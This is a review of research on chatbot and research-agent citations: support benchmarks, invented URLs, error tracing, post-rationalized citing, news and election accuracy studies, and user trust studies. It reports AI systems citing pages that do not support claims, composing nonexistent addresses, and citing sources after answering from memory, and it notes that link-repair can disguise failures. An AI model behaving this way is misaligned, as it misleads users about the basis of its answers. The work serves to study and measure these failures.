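3. Another program fetches each cited page.
4. The link passes if the page returns readable content. Missing pages, paywalls, blocked access and timeouts all fail.
5. A language model reads the sentence and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether they are about the same topic.
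6. A language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair scores 1 if the page supports them or is consistent with them. It scores 0 if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judging model is unsure.

The pairing rule in step 2 can create failures. Suppose a passage gives the Eiffel Tower's opening date, then its height, then how often it is repainted, and ends with a link to an article about the painting. The parser pairs the link with all three claims, and two of the pairs fail if the article covers only the painting. Many readers would have taken the link to cover only the last sentence. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, more cautiously instructs its judge to treat a link as a candidate source, without assuming that it belongs to every assertion near it.

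Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were relevant at least 80% of the time. Only 39% to 77% of pairs passed the support check. Seven of the 11 show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
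| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

With GPT-5.4, about 46 of every 100 pairs linked to a working page on the right topic but failed the support check. A reader who checked only the headline of the linked page would miss nearly all of these failures. The three open-weight models did worse. They produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions, and 24% to 51% of their pairs passed.

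The comparison may rest on fewer than the 130 questions the paper states. Two of the success rates, 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but match 25 and 5 successes out of 30, and all the other rates are also possible with 30. With so few reports, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why a cited page can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. Search systems often rank pages by how close their meaning is to the query. A page showing that a treatment relieves a symptom and a page showing that it doesn't are about equally close, since both mention the treatment and the symptom. This explains which pages reach the model, but not why a model that has read a page then cites it for something the page never states.

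### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues suspected that agents lose track when they read too much. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on tool calls, meaning the number of times the agent could search or use another tool. The support scores were:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
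| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper says support fell by about 42% on average, but this figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its support score and Claude lost 28%, so the average obscures a large difference between the models.

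The samples were probably small. Claude's scores at 50 calls, 98.0% for relevance and 61.2% for support, would fit 48 and 30 out of 49 pairs, and GPT-5.4's score at two calls would fit 11 out of 14. If so, chance could easily explain the differences between neighbouring rows, but not a fall from 79% to 17%.

It is less clear whether information overload caused the drop. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between two and ten calls, and ten calls do not bring in much text for a model of this kind. An agent that has read only a page or two can do little but restate them, so its claims are easy to support. An agent that has read 50 pages will write more sentences that combine several of them. Onweller and colleagues judge each page separately, so both citations in the sentence about cycling would fail under their rules, although Liu and colleagues would have passed them. Separating the two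 explanations would require rescoring the same reports, with each sentence judged against all its cited pages together.

### Is the support score too low?

Shortening the pages could also have lowered the scores. The relevance check used a limit of 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, and the paper doesn't specify whether the support check used the same shortened text. If it did, any claim that rested on a later part of a long document would have counted as absent. Shortening caused a similar problem in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways to answer questions from research papers. A script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which affected 128 of 132 cited claims for one method and none for the other, and the researchers later had to correct the result. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's pairs passed,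 so shortening can have lowered its score by at most 23 points, which limits the possible effect at least for the kinds of page it cites.

The researchers calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Even if they agreed with 90 out of 100, the true agreement rate could be between about 83% and 94%. The measured failure rate also depends on which judge is used. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on identical answers in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict verifiers rejected good citations. A strict judge therefore seems unlikely to explain all of a failure rate above 50%, but it could explain part of it.

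Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect verifier safely. A designer collects citations that people have labelled as unsupported, has the verifier score each one for how likely the source is to support the claim, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of bad citations, the designer flags everything at or below the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

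where *n* is the number of labelled citations. With 99 of them and α at 10%, *k* is 90. A new bad citation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling below the cut-off. The guarantee holds only if new bad citations resemble the labelled ones, and it puts no limit on how many good citations the rule flags along with them.

A more basic problem is that the support check gives the same score, 0, to a claim the page contradicts and a claim it doesn't mention. Onweller and colleagues call the result factual accuracy, but it isn't, because a true claim can have a bad citation and a false one can match an outdated source. Scoring both failures as 0 is reasonable when testing whether a reader can rely on the citation. But a reader should doubt a claim that the page contradicts, and look for another source if the page doesn't mention it. *CompareDR*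 has its judge assess the citation and the fact separately, and doesn't count a page that won't load as a contradiction.

Partial support makes a yes-or-no score even harder to interpret. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions, uses a model to judge each citation from the cited paper's title and abstract. The model rated 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations as supporting the claim, 46% as supporting part of it and 13% as not supporting it. The yes-or-no score is therefore 87% if partial support counts as a yes and 41% if it doesn't.

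The main finding holds despite these problems, because all 11 models were given the same test and every one scored far higher on links and relevance than on support. But the problems make "39% to 77%" a poor estimate of how often a cited claim is wrong.

The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Later models may well do better, but newer models in the test did not always score higher than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5.

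### Web addresses that never existed

Some agents fail even the link test because they invent addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive held a copy, meaning that a real page had since disappeared, and as hallucinated if it held none.

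In a test of ten models and agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of links were dead and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models appeared to be invented, which suggests that these models sometimes composed addresses instead of copying them from search results. In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

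Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds. That seems doubtful because, as they acknowledge, a real page counts as invented if the archive never copied it. Distinguishing stale links from invented ones is still useful to a designer, who can address stale links with a fresher search index and invented ones with a rule that the model may cite only addresses it has visited.

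The researchers also gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown, and let the models use it to check and replace their own links as they wrote. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's breakdown, however, still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. The program classed another 10% to 20% of each model's addresses as unknown, mainly because websites blocked it, though most of a sample worked when the researchers tried them in a real browser. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, in some cases for 14 rounds.

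Checking links in this way takes few resources, and any product that cites the web should do it. But the program rewards a model for finding a page that loads. If a model replaces an invented address with a live page on the same topic, it turns an obvious failure into one that a reader will probably miss.

### Finding where a citation went wrong

A designer can't tell from a low support score what to repair, because many research agents are several agents in a chain. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator plans the work and writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems of this type, using 20 research questions. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

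Their method compares each sentence with what the agent that wrote it had been given. Suppose an orchestrator receives one note that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, with a source, and another that it opened in 1889, without one. It can go wrong in four ways:

- It writes that the tower opened in 1887, which no note supports. This is a hallucination.
- It repeats the date of 1889, relying on a note that has no source.
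- It gives the height but leaves out the citation.
- It combines facts from two sources and cites only one.

If the sentence passes, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the note and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, even though 31% of its sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% for the researchers below it. Much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report, so a designer who counted each agent's mistakes separately would have wrongly focused on the researchers.

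About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent's notes contained the information but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the note itself had no source. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. These were often precise statistics attached to pages that didn't contain them. Both kinds of failure could score 0 on a check like Onweller and colleagues', although lost citations are a record-keeping fault and invented statistics are a reason not to use the system.

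Errors were rare when an agent handled one document at a time. AI-Q made errors in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages and 62% of its summaries of several pages. Cit
support also fell when agents searched more deeply, and both results suggest that models have trouble combining sources.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages in place of the researchers' notes. The other gave it a one-sentence instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are around four points, so the gain is promising but uncertain. The tracing program is also imperfect, and matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

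Tracing requires a record of what each agent read and wrote, and outsiders often can't get one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. For most products, then, only the designer can do this check.

### Supporting a claim and being its source

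A page can support a claim even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then search its documents for one that supports the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful. If the model instead picks a page on Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither. Wallat and colleagues call this after-the-fact citing post-rationalization, and up to 57% of citations in their experiment showed it.

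Nobody can tell from a single answer why a model cited a particular document, so researchers add words to the documents and ask again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a small model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

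Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked. They measure

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites page} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites page} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The second term can change the result completely. In one version of the test, models cited the altered page 79% to 90% of the time, but this is less alarming than it looks because they had already cited that page for another sentence. In the main version, the effect was 9% to 15% on questions answered from Wikipedia and 2.9% on questions answered from other web pages. Three agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

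These results come from models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller than those in leading products. The test may also overstate the problem, because the planted words give the cartoon page some connection to the answer. However, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) also cites evidence from inside a model, where van Dort and Heuss could separate a model's choice to add a citation from the question of whether it had taken the statement from that passage.

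For someone checking one answer, it is enough that the cited page supports the claim. Whether the model took the claim from that page matters more to a designer. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant gives doses from memory and cites leaflets that happen to agree, so every citation passes the support check. When a leaflet changes, the assistant may keep giving the old dose while citing the new leaflet. The designer can test for this by changing a dose in a copy of the leaflet, giving the assistant that copy, and seeing whether the answer changes too.

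### Linking each claim to a passage

Even when a citation is sound, a link to a 40-page document leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence behind it. The agent would keep a graph, a set of records joined by labelled connections, that runs from extracts of the sources through each step of reasoning to the claims. The labels show whether one record supports or contradicts another. Rasheed and colleagues would judge such a system on four measures:

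- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

In the paper's constructed example, an agent draws three claims from four sources. Only one claim is traceable, so coverage is 0.33. Only one of the four citations is sound, a score of 0.25. The report omits the two conflicts between its sources and its claims, so transparency is 0. A reader who saw only the list of sources, all four real and relevant, would not notice these problems.

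Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for links, because a reader of a correct report still has to know which source supports which claim. They say activity logs aren't a substitute, since logs record what an agent did but not why it drew a conclusion. They answer the objection that graphs take too many resources by saying that checking a report by hand can take more than writing it. That is plausible, but they argue for a design without testing it. Their measure of soundness also relies on a program to judge whether sources support claims, so it is subject to the errors that verifiers make.

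Marking the passage that supports a claim could save a lot of time. If finding the evidence for a claim takes three minutes on a whole page and 20 seconds in a marked passage, checking 30 claims takes 10 minutes instead of 90, and it would be worth checking many more claims. But the marked passage has to be the right one, and *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models are much better at citing the right document than at locating the exact evidence within it. A product can at least confirm automatically that a quoted passage appears word for word in the source, which rules out invented quotations.

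*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, distinguishes between whether a source supports a claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Adequacy depends on things like the source's date and the people it studied. For example, a passage on adult doses can fully support an answer about how much of a medicine to take, but a parent who relied on it to measure a child's dose could endanger the child.

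## Journalists check chatbot answers about news and elections

An answer can cite a sound source for every claim and still mislead, as the adult dose would mislead the parent. Editors check their own reporters' work for this kind of fault, and in 2025 public broadcasters checked chatbot answers for it in a study that the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, reviewed 3,062 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

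### How the journalists marked the answers

The broadcasters chose 30 core questions that their audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added questions about local stories. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants and asked them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Most of the published figures cover the 2,709 answers to core questions.

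The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the facts are right and direct quotes match their source.
- Sourcing: whether the cited sources support the claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether a reader can tell which statements are opinions, and whose.
- Editorialisation: whether the answer adds a view of its own that readers might take for the broadcaster's.
- Context: whether a non-expert gets enough information, and enough of the relevant viewpoints, to understand the answer.

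Reviewers rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader" and minor if it would not. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later news wouldn't count against it.

The organisers hid the assistants' names, which should keep a journalist's opinion of a company from affecting the marks, but this probably worked only in part. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it, and Perplexity attached long lists of links, so anyone who had used these products might have recognised them. Hiding the names also could not remove the broadcasters' own stake in the results, because they were judging how assistants treated their journalism and they want more control over how AI companies use it.

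Project teams rechecked every issue that a reviewer had marked as significant. That guards against harsh marking but not against problems that reviewers missed. The report doesn't give a figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, and there are signs that standards varied. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster marked about 120 core answers, enough that chance would rarely move a rate of 45% by more than nine points. The chatbots may answer worse in some languages, but some reviewers may also have been stricter. One remedy is to have several people mark each answer. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test that did this with election answers, in which about half of the answers were rated inaccurate by a majority of their testers.

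### Results, and the change since the BBC's first test

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy, at 20%. The rates of significant issues for each assistant were:

| | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
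| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Facts, leaving out quotes | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the highest rate of significant issues, but the best score on facts. Its rate was high because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, which the study counted as a significant sourcing issue. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes the whole 45% as misrepresentation, which goes too far because an answer without links is hard to check but may be right.

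Many of the factual errors were out-of-date statements. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer naming him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

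The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that the BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists marked answers to 100 questions. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The first round also used paid versions of three of the assistants, which should have improved its results, but it probably included more fast-moving stories, which should have made them worse.

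The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, which is necessary because such results go out of date quickly. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it and had moved to GPT-5 by the time they published. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how assistants perform in December 2026.

### What reviewers catch, and what it costs

The study's examples are its more lasting contribution, because several would probably pass an automatic check of each claim against its source. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source mentions 219 disasters and 25 that climate change made worse, but researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219. The correct proportion was therefore 25 in 29, or 86%, rather than the 11% the answer implies. A program that split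 the sentence into "there were 219 extreme events" and "climate change intensified 25 of them" would find support for both.

A claim can also match its cited source but be an opinion or out of date. In a test by Czech Radio, a Copilot answer presented as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The cited page contained that view, but it was an interview with a politician. In a BBC test, another Copilot answer described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

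Omissions are even harder to detect for a program that starts from the claims in an answer. Asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out the death of a diver, which had delayed the work for weeks. Such an answer can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. An Italian journalist who had followed the story noticed the omission at once.

Reviewers, like programs, depend on the published record, which can be wrong. In October 2026 an American firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's numbers had by then appeared in AI answers about 15 races. The New York Times and other poll aggregators had also included the numbers, so a journalist checking those answers would probably have judged them accurate. A smaller aggregator, FiftyPlusOne,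 exposed the firm by examining its raw data.

Expert review is also slow. Journalists told the EBU that checking a single answer could take multiple hours. If the average was two hours per answer, the study took about 6,100 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work for one person. Readers won't spend that long checking an answer, and companies won't do so for every answer they provide. It makes more sense to have experts mark a sample, which a designer can use to measure how often a faster automatic check is wrong.

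### Election answers in 2026

Voting rules suit this kind of review because official sources settle most questions and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked the models about voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish. For the ordinary voter questions, they first wrote a full answer to each from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions, to catch omissions as well as errors. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then classified each answer.

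In English, 29% of answers to these questions were flawed. About 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and 16% were correct but incomplete. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The researchers conclude that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, but their marking rules suggest a higher figure. They classed an answer as incomplete if following it could cause a voter trouble, such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, all 29% could stop somebody from voting.

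On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the American broadcaster NPR reported on a larger study. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe 151,872 answers from seven platforms about 63 close races. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

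NPR also ran its own test, posing as three invented New York voters. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the test and the companies' replies. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, in which NPR often said the voter was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters a list of names.

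OpenAI replied that this experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair for the lists of candidates, but it doesn't apply to the 13.9%, which came from ordinary search questions.

Anthropic's objection does bear on the error rates, because part of the study reached Claude through the interface for software developers, where some of the consumer app's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the app internally and found similar responses. Publishing the paired responses would let others judge. Anthropic also said that requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during one week in September. That figure measures how often people ask for voting advice, not the quality of Claude's answers about deadlines.

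Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Meta cited its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not reply.

### Why the headline rates don't compare

*Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)* reports a further study, by Forum AI, with much higher rates. Each study's figure depends heavily on what it counts as a failure:

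| Study | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news, mid-2025 | 20%: significant accuracy issue | 81%: any issue, however minor |
| Forum AI, elections, published May 2026 | 36%: at least one factual error | 90%: failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, voting, June 2026 | 12%: outdated or inaccurate | 29%: also counts incomplete answers |
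| Innovating for the Public Good, voting, October 2026 | 5.9%: could mislead a voter | 13.9%: outdated or inaccurate |

The 12% and 13.9% figures use the same definition, but they may be close only by luck, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose its states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. It tested Grok, DeepSeek and Muse Spark, which the other study left out, and didn't test Copilot, which produced many of the other study's errors. The studies were also four months apart, long enough for companies to change their products.

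Comparisons within a study are safer. De la Fuente and colleagues asked the same models the same questions in English and Spanish, and found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Even within a study, small gaps between models mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, but with 150 English answers from each, the difference could easily be chance.

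### Different answers on different days

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, so they couldn't tell whether a chatbot would have given the same answer the next day. Full Fact, which repeated its questions daily, made consistency one of its five criteria, alongside factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. It found few clear failures of consistency, but in one of them a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

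Suppose a chatbot gives the right registration deadline 80% of the time. It will probably pass a single test, although one voter in five gets the wrong date. Over hundreds of questions, lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel out, so a study that asks each question once can still estimate an average error rate, but it can't identify which questions the chatbot answers unreliably.

A voter who got the wrong date could ask again another day and, if the answers are independent, would have an 80% chance of getting the right one. The voter would still have to find out which of the two dates was correct. If the chatbot is using the previous election's deadline, it may give the same wrong date every time. The voter could find the correct date on the state's election website in a minute or two, but ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to those sites less than half the time in tests by States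 United (2026), an American group that works on elections.

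## What chatbot users do with confidence labels and sources

A voter can check a registration deadline in a minute or two, but many chatbot products leave it to the user to decide whether to check. These products put links beside an answer, sometimes add a label showing how confident the system is, and include a warning that AI can make mistakes. How well these features protect users depends on how people use them.

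Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *When Should I Trust This?*. In 2025 the researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were Americans who already used AI chatbots or similar tools.

### What people say they do

Of the survey's 1,000 respondents, 947 said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The survey asked how often people took each of seven steps, from looking something up online to talking it over with a friend, so the 947 probably include people who rarely take any of them. The most common steps were searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic.

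About 80% of respondents had noticed at least one false chatbot answer in the previous 30 days. Even so, average agreement among all respondents with the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10 on a five-point scale, close to neutral. Most respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy themselves.

### Four meanings of "85% confident"

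The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Suppose an answer with 30 claims carries the label "85% confident". Going by the interviews, a reader could take this in at least four ways:

- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- 85% of the answer is right, so four or five of the 30 claims are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains none is below 1%.
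- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites, which may itself be wrong.
- The system has already checked the answer.

The last reading is the most dangerous, because it removes the reason to check. One interviewee said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between readings during a single interview. Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each reading is, but they do show that a bare percentage is ambiguous. A designer could avoid the ambiguity by writing "about 15 in every 100 answers with this label contain a mistake", if somebody has measured that rate.

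### How much labels change people's opinions

Each participant in the experiment looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was either right or wrong, and it was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of five: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

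People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for answers marked as low-confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer with a high-confidence label looked roughly as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one.

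In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants trusted the chatbot most when it had a plain high or low confidence label and least when it had a percentage, but the difference was small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.13. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who saw the plain label would be more trusting about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on trust. Whether the answer was right had a very large effect, with a *d* of 1.94, so a person who saw a right answer would be more trusting than a person who saw a wrong one about 91% of the time.

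These ratings measure impressions. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not open sources and did not have to act on the answers, so the results can't show whether a label would stop someone from taking the wrong dose.

### Clicks compared with claims

Researchers who recorded what people did found much less checking than the survey suggests. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine chat systems and logged when they hovered over or clicked a reference. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, so they had more reason to check than most users have. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

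The sample of twelve students is very small, and how alarming the 12% click rate is may depend on what it measures. If students opened 12% of the links, they opened about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 on average, and that is a reasonable spot check. But the rate could also mean that they opened any links at all for only about one answer in eight.

Larger experiments also found that most people don't open links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight answers each, four of them with links to three sources. 189 people never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time. When the same researchers had 16 other people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment. Having to explain themselves to a researcher may have made people more careful.

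In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants opened a link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. If people overstate their checking this much minutes after doing it, the survey's 94.7% is probably too high as well.

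### Why explanations persuade and links reassure

To measure overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues used 12 hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Answers came from an invented assistant called Theta and were wrong half the time. Some included a paragraph of explanation, some had links, some had both and some had neither. People then gave their own final answer:

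| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with wrong answers is high in every row. The differences between rows are more informative than the levels of agreement.

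Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated how well each answer was justified on a scale of 1 to 7, and wrong answers with explanations scored 5.51, compared with 5.52 for right ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to have follow-up questions. They had one for 65% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but for only 28% of those with an explanation.

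Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

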